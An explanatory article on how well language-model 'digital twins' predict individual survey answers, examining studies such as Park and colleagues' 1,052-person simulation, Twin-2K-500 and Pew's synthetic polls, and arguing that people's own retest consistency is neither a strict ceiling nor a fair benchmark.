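# Language-model simulations of individuals, and people's own consistency as a limit on predicting what they would want

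## Predicting one person's answers, and asking that person twice

Researchers simulate an individual by giving a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, information about a real person and asking it to answer questions as that person would. These simulations are also called generative agents or digital twins. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers also asked the adults the same questions twice, about two weeks apart. On a standard social survey, simulations built from an interview and other survey answers matched 72.8 percent of the adults' first answers, while the adults' own second answers matched 79.5 percent.

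One question in that survey asks whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. A participant might choose "wrong only sometimes" in June 2024 and "not wrong at all" two weeks later, having learned nothing relevant in between. Suppose a simulation of her predicts "wrong only sometimes". Park and colleagues score predictions against the first round, so this one counts as correct, but it would be an error against the second. Comparing the simulation with her own consistency treats her later answer as an attempt to reproduce her earlier one. By that measure the simulation did better than she did on this question, which is odd when the opinion is her own. It is unclear whether the right target is the June answer, the later one, the odds of her giving either, or some opinion that lies behind both.

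### From an interview to a predicted answer

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it about how people of different backgrounds live, vote and worship. Conditioning the model on a person means putting material about that person into the prompt, the text the model works from. In Park and colleagues' project, the prompt contained the transcript of a two-hour interview, in which participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, or the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. It then listed up to four new questions with their permitted answers, and instructed the model to predict how the person had answered them. The model is the same for everyone, and the full transcript goes into the prompt again with each query, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*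 (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the project.

The researchers withheld each person's own answer to the question being tested, but the transcript sometimes contains it in other words. In other cases, the model has to infer it. For example, a participant might mention being enrolled in school but say nothing about a supervisor at work, which a full-time student probably doesn't have. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by adjusting its internal parameters on other participants' answers to the same questions, which gives it an advantage over a model that works from the prompt alone.

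Predicting one person's answer is a different task from predicting how a population divides. Suppose 60 percent of people favour a policy and 40 percent oppose it. A program that predicts "favour" for everybody gets 60 percent of individuals right but describes the population badly, because it predicts no opponents. A program that assigns the two answers at random in a ratio of 60 to 40 reproduces the division but gets only 52 percent of individuals right on average (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Neither program uses information about any particular person. The first program's score is the most-common-answer baseline, and a simulation has to beat it before its accuracy is evidence that it can tell people apart.

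Most surveys measure opinion across a population. NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, designed it mainly to draw a new random sample each time. This design can show that national opinion has changed, but not which people changed their minds. If a tenth of the public switches from yes to no while another tenth switches from no to yes, the totals stay the same. Detecting those switches requires interviewing the same people again, as the survey did at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

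### The four kinds of outcome

The General Social Survey (GSS) has questioned samples of American adults since 1972. It covers opinions on topics such as government spending, race relations and the existence of God, as well as facts, such as whether the respondent has a supervisor. Park and colleagues used 177 multiple-choice questions from the core that the survey repeats in every round, and six more that call for a number. A multiple-choice prediction counts as right only if it names the exact option, so if someone said "always wrong", predicting "almost always wrong" is as much an error as predicting "not wrong at all". The mix of facts and opinions also matters, because people answer some kinds of question more consistently than others. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, found that objective items, especially facts about demography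 and religion, were generally more reliable than subjective ones.

The Big Five inventory is a personality questionnaire. Participants rate how well each of 44 statements describes them, and the researchers average the ratings into five scores between 1 and 5, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Averaging hides some inconsistency in individual ratings. If eight statements measure a trait and a participant rates one of them a point lower the second time, her score for that trait falls by only an eighth of a point.

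Economic games replace opinions with choices that cost money. Park and colleagues used five:

- In the dictator game a participant divides $5 between herself and another participant, who has no say in the matter.
- The trust game supplies two of the five, one for each role. The first player has $3 and sends any part of it to the second; the organisers triple whatever she sends, and the second player decides how much to give back.
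- In the public goods game four players hold $4 each and may pay into a common pot, which the organisers double and divide equally. Each dollar paid in returns only fifty cents to the payer, but the group as a whole gets two dollars.
- In the prisoner's dilemma both players earn $6 if both cooperate and $4 if both defect. A defector who meets a cooperator takes $8 and leaves the other with $2, so defecting pays $2 more whatever the other player does.

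Each participant's bonus depended on one of the games, but she did not know which. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they could compare predictions across games. For example, a participant who gives away $1 of her $5 scores 0.2. If a simulation predicts that she will give $2.50, which scores 0.5, its error is 0.3. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors, whether the prediction is too high or too low.

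The last kind of outcome comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to a treatment or control group and compare the groups afterwards. In one of the five published experiments that Park and colleagues reran, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications. One group read that he did it on purpose and the other that it was an accident, and the researchers then counted how many in each group chose to take part in a task about blame and punishment. No participant read both versions, so the effect exists only as a difference between groups. The simulations pass the test if a thousand of them, sorted into the same conditions, show a difference of similar size. This is the population task again, and a simulation could pass it while getting many individuals wrong.

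### Measuring agreement

Retest agreement is the share of questions on which a person gives the same answer both times. If the imaginary participant answers ten questions in June and repeats eight of those answers two weeks later, her retest agreement is 80 percent. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a prediction matches the answer the person gave. A simulation that matches seven of her ten June answers has an accuracy of 70 percent. Normalized accuracy is accuracy divided by retest agreement, here 0.875. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme on AI copies of personalities, points out that a normalized figure is not a raw rate of agreement. A simulation that matched eight of the ten June answers would score 1.0 despite getting two wrong, and one that matched nine would score above 1.

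Reliability is the correlation, across people, between two measurements of the same thing. Its maximum is 1, which means that the second measurement puts people in the same order, with the same relative spacing, as the first. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* gives the example of a 1968 study that found a correlation of 0.85 between the personal incomes people reported at two different times. Reliability can be high even if no one repeats an answer. If every respondent reported exactly $1,000 more the second time, the correlation would still be 1.

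The reverse can happen on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. If 98 of 100 people say yes in June and 98 say yes two weeks later, but a different pair says no each time, then 96 people have given the same answer twice. The correlation is still about zero, because knowing who said no in June doesn't help predict who says no later.

Response instability is the share of people who answer an identical question differently the second time. If 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 20 switch, instability is 20 percent. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) attach three conditions to this number: nothing material has changed between the two askings, respondents don't remember the first one, and those who drop out are as likely to change their answers as those who stay. Under these conditions, the practical maximum for a yes-or-no question is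 50 percent, the rate at which people would switch if they answered by tossing a coin each time.

A longer gap between rounds gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time for events to change their views, so two weeks is a compromise. Park and colleagues argue that few attitudes in the GSS should change in so short a time, which is plausible, but some participants may well have remembered what they said in June, and that would make them look more consistent than they are. Dropout could have the same effect, because careful respondents may have been more likely to return. Of the 1,458 people whom the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, 1,052 completed the second.

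### Answers, attitudes and wishes

All of these measures start from recorded answers. An answer is an event, such as a woman picking one of four options on a certain day in June, and researchers take it to express a state of mind, which they call an attitude. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued against the standard view that a respondent who says she favours something is reporting a favourable feeling she already had. Even a respondent who does have such a feeling goes through several steps to reach an answer. In an account by the psychologists Tourangeau and Rasinski, which Zaller and Feldman summarise, she decides what the issue is, searches her mind for relevant thoughts, combines them into an attitude, and fits that attitude to the available options.

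The imaginary participant may have changed her answer at the last of these steps. Perhaps her view lay between "wrong only sometimes" and "not wrong at all" on both occasions and she rounded it differently each time, so her answer changed even though her attitude stayed the same. Or perhaps in June she thought of a friend's unplanned pregnancy, and two weeks later she thought of the years she spent with her husband before their wedding. In that case, it is much less clear what her attitude was.

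Predictions of what a person would want in a case she has never considered are even harder to test. Suppose she falls into a coma, and her family must decide about a treatment that did not exist when she could last speak for herself. There is no recorded answer from her to compare with a prediction, so no one can compute its accuracy. Researchers can get closer by inventing cases. The studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had participants make moral choices between hypothetical patients and repeated some of the comparisons. Few participants can have had a view about a particular pair beforehand. But participants consider the case when they choose, and the researchers still have only an answer given on the spot to a short description. That answer might differ from what a participant would want after a day's thought or at a real bedside.

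A good score on the GSS is therefore primarily evidence about a person's answers. *Identity from the Outside* treats such scores as the strongest evidence so far that a model can resemble a particular person, and as a measure of one deliberately narrow facet of that resemblance. Inferring her attitudes from her answers requires some theory of how answers arise, and inferring her wishes requires the further assumption that whatever produces her answers to familiar questions would also produce her answers to unfamiliar ones.

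Inconsistency casts doubt on both steps. The participant may have had an opinion about sex before marriage all along, but misread an option or clicked in haste one of the two times she answered. In that case her answer was determinate, meaning that facts about her had fixed it before anyone asked, and her inconsistency limits only what other people can find out. Or she may have had no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have none and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer; such an answer is called a nonattitude. Others hold that people form a preference while answering, called a constructed preference, or that human choice is partly random even when the preference is real.

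Her two answers look the same on all of these accounts. Zaller and Feldman note that two interviews are not enough to distinguish a real change of mind from random fluctuation. The accounts differ in whether more information about her could help. If she had an opinion, a longer interview or a better question might recover it, and a simulation that misses it has made a mistake. But if she had none, no amount of information about her would reveal one. A simulation could then at best get her answer probabilities right, meaning the chance that she would give each answer if someone could ask her repeatedly under the same conditions.

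A question can have a determinate answer even if the person has never considered it. A woman who has refused meat on principle for thirty years would almost certainly refuse a kind of sausage she had never heard of.

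## Tests with other people and other questions

The interviews behind Park and colleagues' scores are not public, so other researchers cannot freely rerun the tests. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) set out to collect a comparable dataset that anyone can download. It covers 2,058 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### Two thousand people and 500 questions

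The participants answered 500 questions in three rounds, about a week apart, in early 2025. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk. They also included 16 classic experiments on errors of judgement and a list of 40 products that participants could choose to buy or not at a stated price. A fourth round repeated the 88 questions in the experiments and the product list. It opened two weeks after the third round and about four weeks after the first, so the gap between a person's two answers depended on which round first asked the question.

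For each participant, the researchers put the answers to the other questions into the prompt and had a language model predict the 88. A yes-or-no prediction is scored as right or wrong, while a prediction on a scale scores 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's length. If a participant answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is one step out of a possible six and the score is 0.83. Participants reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.72 percent accuracy by this measure. The digital twins reached 71.72 percent, about 88 percent of the participants' score.

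Park and colleagues' simulations reached a similar share on the General Social Survey, about 92 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, while partial credit makes a high score easier to reach. Random guessing scores 59.17 percent on the Twin-2K-500 questions, which is 72 percent of the participants' retest score. The twins scored 12.55 points above random guessing, a little over half of the 22.55-point gap between random guessing and the retest.

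More elaborate methods didn't raise accuracy much. Toubia and colleagues tried over a dozen, including other models, summaries of each person's answers and some fine-tuning, and accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 71.9 percent. Some of the errors were large and one-sided. One question was whether participants would take a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death against a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it. About 45 percent refused, but the model predicted refusal for only 4 percent.

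### New questions for the same people

The first test had not compared the twins with predictions from demographics alone, so it could not show how much the hundreds of other answers improved the predictions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The team, which includes most of the researchers behind the dataset, invited the same panel to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 members did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. The researchers had designed some of the studies from scratch, so those results could not have been in the model's training data.

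They made each prediction with different amounts of information. The table gives the averages across outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy follows the same partial-credit rule as before. The correlation measures, for each outcome, whether the people who gave higher answers were also predicted to give higher answers. Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It improved the correlation more, but the correlation is still weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

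Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each person, not across people for each question. A model can do well on Park and colleagues' measure without knowing anything about the individual, by predicting that nearly everybody agrees with one statement and rejects another.

Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they found was only 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to minimise randomness in its answers.

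### How accuracy and correlation come apart

If 100 people rate how wrong it is to steal from a charity on a scale from 1 to 7, ninety might answer 7 and ten might answer 5. A simulation that predicts 7 for everyone would be exactly right for ninety people and two points off for ten, so its accuracy would be 0.97. Its correlation with the answers can't be calculated, because its predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

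Now suppose another simulation predicts 5 for ten people, but they are the wrong ten. Its accuracy is still 0.93, and its predictions match the population's distribution of answers exactly, but it identifies none of the dissenters and its correlation is slightly negative. Conversely, a simulation that identifies the right ten but predicts every answer two steps too low has a perfect correlation and an accuracy of only 0.67.

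Dividing by people's own consistency makes the first simulation look even better. If a different ten people answer 5 two weeks later, the participants reproduce their own answers with an accuracy of 0.93. The simulation that predicts 7 for everyone then has a normalized accuracy of 1.04, even though it contains no information about anyone.

Real outcomes are rarely so lopsided, but one in the new studies comes close. Participants rated how much they felt a lack of control, and predictions from demographics alone had an accuracy of 0.892 and a correlation of 0.105. With all the earlier answers, accuracy rose only to 0.907, while the correlation rose to 0.555. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographics might lead to a prediction of 3 for both, while the full information might lead to predictions of 3 and 5, which are still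 off by one each but put the two people in the right order.

The right measure depends on how the simulation will be used. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something only needs to rank them correctly. Someone deciding on behalf of a particular woman needs her actual answer, especially where she differs from other people. If most people answer a question the same way, high average accuracy on it is no evidence that a simulation would predict her answer correctly when hers is different.

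### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the errors. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that predictions differ too little from person to person. The twins' answers were less spread out than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A related fault is stereotyping. Even when the model had hundreds of a person's answers to work from, its predictions were closer to predictions based on demographics than to what the person really said. They differed from the demographic predictions by 13 percent of the scale on average, and from the person's real answers by 25 percent.

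The twins also showed representation bias, in that they were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers were ideologically distorted as well. For example, they were more favourable to algorithmic hiring than the participants' own answers.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected more knowledge and more calculation than people's own. For example, the twins were more likely to choose online content strategically, to influence what a platform would recommend later. This distortion sometimes disappears in famous experiments. In a classic published study, the twins strongly tended to stay with a preselected option, as people do, but they showed no such tendency in a newly designed study, probably because the model's training data included the classic result. If so, the twins' success on well-known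 experiments is weak evidence that they will succeed on new ones.

A better model might not have done much better with the same information. Peng and colleagues checked this by training XGBoost, a standard program for statistical prediction, separately for each outcome. Unlike the language model, XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 participants to learn from and the same personal information, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is impressive because the language model was given no answers to the new question. Still, the comparison suggests that 500 answers to standard questionnaires carry only limited information about how someone will respond to something different.

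### Other models, another country, another subject

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six other language models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks with the original scoring. The models' average accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. The highest average was 88 percent of the participants' retest score from the fourth round, the same ratio as with the original model.

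Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher, which fits Peng and colleagues' explanation of the high correlations that Park and colleagues reported. The six models' accuracies in predicting individuals were within about four points of one another, but one model reproduced 11 of the 16 group-level experimental effects and another only five.

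Zhang and Ma also varied the information they gave the model, and found that its relevance mattered much more than its amount. They had the model predict participants' ratings on the 44 statements of the Big Five inventory from several selections of their other answers. Using all of these answers worked best overall, but a much narrower selection, closely related to the personality traits, worked nearly as well and occasionally better. Demographics alone did clearly worse.

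In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested models on members of the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks. In one, the models had to predict people's 2023 answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, on subjects such as health, politics and personality. The models were given personal information from one-off surveys before 2023, so the task was not simply to repeat an old answer.

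With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched the person's exact answer 47.8 percent of the time. Background facts such as age, income and household raised this to 50.7 percent. A summary of the person's earlier answers, together with the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions, raised it to 53.1 percent. Without personal information, the model had to guess which answers were popular in the Netherlands, so a baseline that always gave the sample's most common answer to each question might have scored higher than 47.8 percent. Some of the 5.3-point gain may therefore come from better guesses about Dutch people in general.

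The models' predictions of how answers were spread across the population improved more. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual spread for each question, where 0 means that they are identical. This distance fell from 0.530 when the models had no personal information to 0.306 when they had the most. The models predicted exact answers best on questions that most people answered alike and for people with common patterns of answers.

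*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) examines retirement saving. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA. They compared two kinds of simulation of the same people, who had taken part in a European survey of adults aged 50 and over. One kind used seven demographic facts, and the other used those facts together with the person's other survey answers, about 175 in all. The researchers used both to predict people's attitudes to the future, willingness to take financial risks and financial knowledge. They withheld the answer being predicted, but much of the remaining information came from the same survey and dealt with related matters, such as employment and finances.

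Simulations based on demographics alone gave predictions too close to the average. Their simulated respondents were also too knowledgeable, giving too few wrong answers and too few "don't know" replies. The additional answers reduced both faults but did not remove them. Garzón and colleagues also tested whether the advantage carried over to findings about a population. They tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, using simulations of people who had answered the General Social Survey in 2004. In both kinds of simulation, attitudes to the future, risk tolerance and financial knowledge predicted how much people save. Only the simulations with the additional answers also showed that each factor's effect depends on the others, but some effects still had the wrong size or direction.

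### Pew's synthetic polls

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of whether simulations could replace the people in a poll. According to its *Methodology* (2026), researchers built a simulated twin for each of the panel members they selected from three surveys between January and April that year. The largest group had 6,700 members. The researchers weighted the twins' answers as they would real respondents' answers, then compared the resulting percentages with the real polls. The test therefore measured how well the twins reproduced results for the population, although each twin represented one person.

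*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One cause was that the twins' answers varied too little. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. China was the answer of 98 percent of the twins, compared with 42 percent of American adults. Another 24 percent of the adults thought both countries benefit equally, 19 percent were unsure and 10 percent answered the United States.

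These percentages also limit how many twins can have matched their own respondent. Only 42 percent of respondents answered China, so at most 42 percent of twins can have matched by giving that answer, and the few twins with other answers could add at most 2 percent. The twins' accuracy on this question was therefore no more than about 44 percent. Giving everyone the most common answer would be right for 42 percent, so personal information can have improved accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

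The twins' answers lost more variety within demographic groups than between them. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups, as one would expect from the stereotyping that Peng and colleagues found. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within five points of the real results on partly different sets of questions (Pew Research Center, *Appendix B*, 2026).

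The twins also did poorly on recent events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's approval rating among real respondents was 37 percent in January 2026 and 34 percent in April, but the twins put it at 46 percent both times. Their estimates were close for Democrats. Among Republicans, real approval had fallen to 69 percent by April, while the twins' estimate was 88 percent. A rating of 46 percent would have been about right in February 2025, so the model may have been relying on outdated information from its training.

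In a test with surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhang and Ma added the date and a summary of current events to the prompt. The models usually recognised the information, but their predictions hardly improved.

### Where personal information helped

The studies differ in what they predicted and in how close the information was to the target questions.

| Study | What it predicted | Information supplied, and target questions | Human retest |
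|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | Individuals and experimental effects | Personality, abilities and money attitudes; judgement experiments and purchases | Yes, after two to four weeks |
| Peng and colleagues | Individuals and group averages | The same panel's earlier answers; new studies on many subjects | None reported |
| Zhang and Ma | Individuals and experimental effects | The same data, including answers closely related to the target traits | Available from the original dataset |
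| Jia and colleagues | Individuals and distributions of answers | Earlier survey answers; later questions from other questionnaires | None reported |
| Garzón and colleagues | Individuals, countries and one study's findings | Answers to the same survey; related financial questions, some from other surveys | None reported |
| Pew Research Center | Population percentages | Profiles of panel members; opinions, many on current affairs | None reported |

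Comparisons between rows are rough because the studies used different scoring rules and people. Comparisons within a study are more reliable when the researchers changed the information given to the models but kept the target questions the same. Personal information helped Zhang and Ma's models most when it was closely related to the trait in question. Jia and colleagues' models improved a little further when the prompt included the earlier answers most similar to the new questions. Related information may also have helped with predicting the feeling of lacking control, since the panel had already filled in questionnaires on anxiety and depression.

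Peng and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects and found that the same kind of information helped to rank people but barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions. On questions about current politics, a detailed profile could not make up for events that had changed people's minds since the profile was made.

Results on unfamiliar questions may be weak because the model lacks relevant information, or because people answer such questions less consistently. Retesting participants could help distinguish between these explanations, but the only retest among the six studies covers the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Nobody knows how closely participants would have reproduced their own answers for the 164 new outcomes.

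## Why retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

A simulation could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them on a retest. Suppose a woman repeats only 80 percent of her answers. Her second answers vary by chance just as her first ones do, so someone who knew which answer she usually gives to each question could predict more than 80 percent of her first answers.

### Her usual answer and her second answer

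Suppose an interviewer asks a woman on two occasions whether she favours the death penalty for murder, and each time she has a 70 percent chance of saying yes, regardless of her other answer. She says yes twice with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and no twice with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so her expected retest agreement is 58 percent. A simulation that always predicts yes is right 70 percent of the time.

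The simulation has no information about how any particular toss will come out. It scores higher because its prediction stays the same and only her answer varies, whereas in a retest both answers vary.

The result holds for any number of options. Call the probabilities of her possible answers p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and call the largest of them m. Her expected retest agreement is the sum of their squares. Each square is a probability multiplied by itself, which can't be more than the same probability multiplied by m, so

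p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² ≤ m × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = m,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Always guessing her likeliest answer has an expected accuracy of exactly m. Her expected retest agreement is therefore never higher than the accuracy of the best guess. The two are equal only if all the answers she might give are equally likely, or if there is only one answer she might give. With three options and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, her retest agreement is 0.46, while the best guess is right 60 percent of the time.

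Simulations have exceeded retest agreement on a few questions. Park and colleagues first ran their study with the model GPT-4o and later reran the simulations with a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. In the GPT-4o version, one such question was whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The simulations matched 97 percent of the first answers, which is 1.05 times the participants' own retest agreement of about 92 percent. The interviewer had asked almost the same question, so the transcript often contained the answer. If a participant then clicked the wrong option in the second round, this lowered her retest agreement but did not affect the simulation's score.

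### How far above the retest the ceiling could be

For a yes-or-no question, one person's retest agreement r determines how often the best guess would be right. If p is the probability of her likelier answer, then r = p² + (1 − p)², and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate r of 0.58 gives a ceiling of 0.7, as expected. But researchers never observe r for one person on one question, because two answers either match or don't. They observe R, the average over many people and questions, and the same R can come with different ceilings.

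For a given average retest agreement, the ceiling on prediction is lower when some people are more inconsistent than others. If two people each have an agreement of 0.58, the best guess about either is right 70 percent of the time. If one has an agreement of 0.50 and the other 0.66, the average is still 0.58, but the best guesses are right 50 and 78 percent of the time, or 64 percent on average. With an average agreement of R, the ceiling ranges from (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2, when everyone is equally inconsistent, down to R, when some people never vary and the rest answer at random.

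Of the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, 52 have two options, and on these the participants' average retest agreement was 88.4 percent. The ceiling therefore lies between 88.4 and 93.8 percent, if the assumptions hold. Two imaginary populations mark the ends of this range:

- Everyone leans one way on every question and gives that answer 93.8 percent of the time. Someone who knew each person's leaning would be right 93.8 percent of the time.
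- On any question, 76.8 percent of people have a firm answer and 23.2 percent toss a coin. Someone who knew all of the firm answers would get those right and half of the coin tosses, which makes 88.4 percent.

Both populations would repeat 88.4 percent of their answers. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched 83.8 percent of answers to these questions. That is 4.6 points below the best possible score for the coin-tossers, and much of what remains to be predicted about them is chance. It is 10 points below the best possible score for the other population, and the simulation could gain all 10 by identifying leanings it missed.

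Park and colleagues asked people twice. Asking a third time would not show which population is the real one, at least not by counting how many people are consistent, because 82.6 percent of either population would give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time would help, because only 2 percent of the people who lean one way would split their answers evenly between yes and no, compared with 8.7 percent of the population that includes coin-tossers.

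Questions with more options have a looser limit. The square of the largest probability is one term in the sum of squares, so m can't be more than the square root of a person's retest agreement, and the average ceiling can't be more than √R. Across all 150 questions, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, which puts the ceiling between 79.5 and 89.2 percent. The combined simulations, meaning those built from both interviews and surveys, scored 72.8 percent, which is between 6.7 and 16.4 points below that ceiling.

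The range is also wide in surveys where people are less consistent. Jenke and King estimated an average response instability of 23 percent across 53 surveys in which people answered the same two-option question twice. That corresponds to 77 percent agreement, which implies a ceiling between 77 and 86.7 percent.

### Memory, real change and the day of the interview

These calculations assume that answers are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. Participants who remember their first answer break the first assumption. If the woman with a 70 percent chance of saying yes remembers and repeats her earlier answer half the time, and otherwise answers afresh, her retest agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79. The best guess about her first answer is still right only 70 percent of the time, so her retest agreement is now higher than the ceiling on prediction accuracy.

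If participants remembered even a modest share of their earlier answers, the range for the ceiling would be lower. Suppose they repeated a remembered answer on a fifth of the two-option questions and answered the rest afresh. Agreement among the fresh answers would be 85.5 percent rather than 88.4, and the ceiling would lie between 85.5 and 92.1 percent.

It is hard to know how much people remember. Jenke and King build on an experiment in which 9,472 people answered the same question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between, and none mentioned the repetition. But each question was a choice between two profiles made up of lists of attributes, and such profiles are easy to confuse with one another. A question about the existence of God is probably easier to remember, even after two weeks.

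Real change between the two rounds can lower retest agreement without making a person harder to predict. Someone who loses her job between the rounds may say in June that she is satisfied with her finances and two weeks later that she is not. Both answers might be entirely predictable from her circumstances, but the retest counts them as a disagreement. The change doesn't lower the score of a simulation compared only with her June answer.

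The simulation may also benefit from the timing of the interview. Participants gave it in the first round, before they filled in the questionnaires, and some may have done both on the same day. Suppose a participant had quarrelled with a neighbour that morning. She might complain about it in the interview and then answer that most people can't be trusted, although she usually says they can. A simulation that uses the complaint could predict this unusual answer, which someone who knew only her usual one would get wrong. Two weeks later the quarrel is over and she gives her usual answer, which lowers her retest agreement. The simulation's higher accuracy for that day would not show that it predicts her usual answers any better.

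Park and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the first round by scoring the simulations against the second-round answers instead. They report that the types of simulation came out in the same order of accuracy and that the results did not materially change. In the first round, simulations built from interviews were 9 points more accurate than simulations built only from demographic facts, and the second-round check makes it unlikely that this advantage was mostly due to mood. But they don't give the scores, and a small advantage from the day of the interview could leave the order intact. To detect one, we would need to know how much accuracy the interview simulations lost in the second round. Simulations built from demographics alone matched about 60 percent of the answers in both rounds, but we would not expect them to lose accuracy, because they contained nothing from the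 interview.

The researchers also compared their retest with the survey's own panels, which had three rounds, two years apart. Having three rounds makes it possible to estimate error separately from change. Careless or noisy answers weaken the correlation between any two rounds equally, but real changes of opinion accumulate, so they weaken it more over four years than over two. Hout and Hastings used this difference to estimate how reliable each question would be if nobody's opinion changed.

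Park and colleagues could match 131 of their questions to those estimates. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, against an estimated reliability of 0.73, and were higher than the reliability on 108 of the questions. If many participants had changed their minds within two weeks, the correlations should have been lower than the reliability. The researchers conclude that opinions changed little and that participants probably remembered some of their earlier answers, although filling in a form online rather than talking to an interviewer could also have made people more consistent. The gap was largest for attitudes to gender and the family, at 0.75 against 0.57, and much smaller for religious beliefs, at 0.92 against 0.85. Memory would produce this pattern, since remembering an answer increases consistency most where people would otherwise vary most.

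If real changes of opinion had lowered retest agreement on some questions, normalized accuracy should be highest on the questions where the panels show opinions shifting most over two years. Park and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by stability and found no consistent trend. Normalized accuracy was 0.92 on the least stable third, 0.87 on the middle third and 0.91 on the most stable.

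Dropout probably raised retest agreement too. Simulations of 415 people who gave an interview but did not complete the second round predicted their first answers about 4 points less accurately than simulations of the people who returned. The dropouts also gave fewer of the usual answers to questions testing whether they understood the money games (7.4 out of 12, compared with 8.5), which suggests that they paid less attention. Their retest agreement is unknown, but it would probably have been lower.

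Park and colleagues describe their retest as a generous estimate of how predictable a single answer is, and therefore a demanding standard for simulations. Memory and dropout do make the estimate generous, but chance variation in the second answer pulls it below the ceiling. Two rounds of answers aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

### What dividing by the retest leaves out

Even if the retest were a perfect ceiling, normalized accuracy would still make predictors with no information about individuals look better than they are, as it did with random guessing on the Twin-2K-500 questions. On Park and colleagues' 150 questions, always predicting the most common answer is 59.3 percent accurate, which is a normalized accuracy of 75 percent.

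Predicting each person's answers from the most common answer is 20.2 points less accurate than using their own retest answers. The combined simulations closed 13.5 points of that gap, or 67 percent. This percentage is a better measure of how much a simulation has learned about individuals than normalized accuracy, which is 92 percent for the combined simulations.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by the retest | Progress from most common answer to retest |
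|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages in the third column are ratios of averages, so some differ by a point from the published figures. By those percentages, the demographic simulations seem to be three-quarters of the way to the goal. In the last column, which measures progress from the most common answer, the demographic simulations have made almost no progress and the interview simulations are halfway there. Park and colleagues make a similar calculation in their supplement, but start from the demographic simulations, and find that interviews and surveys together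 close 65 percent of the gap.

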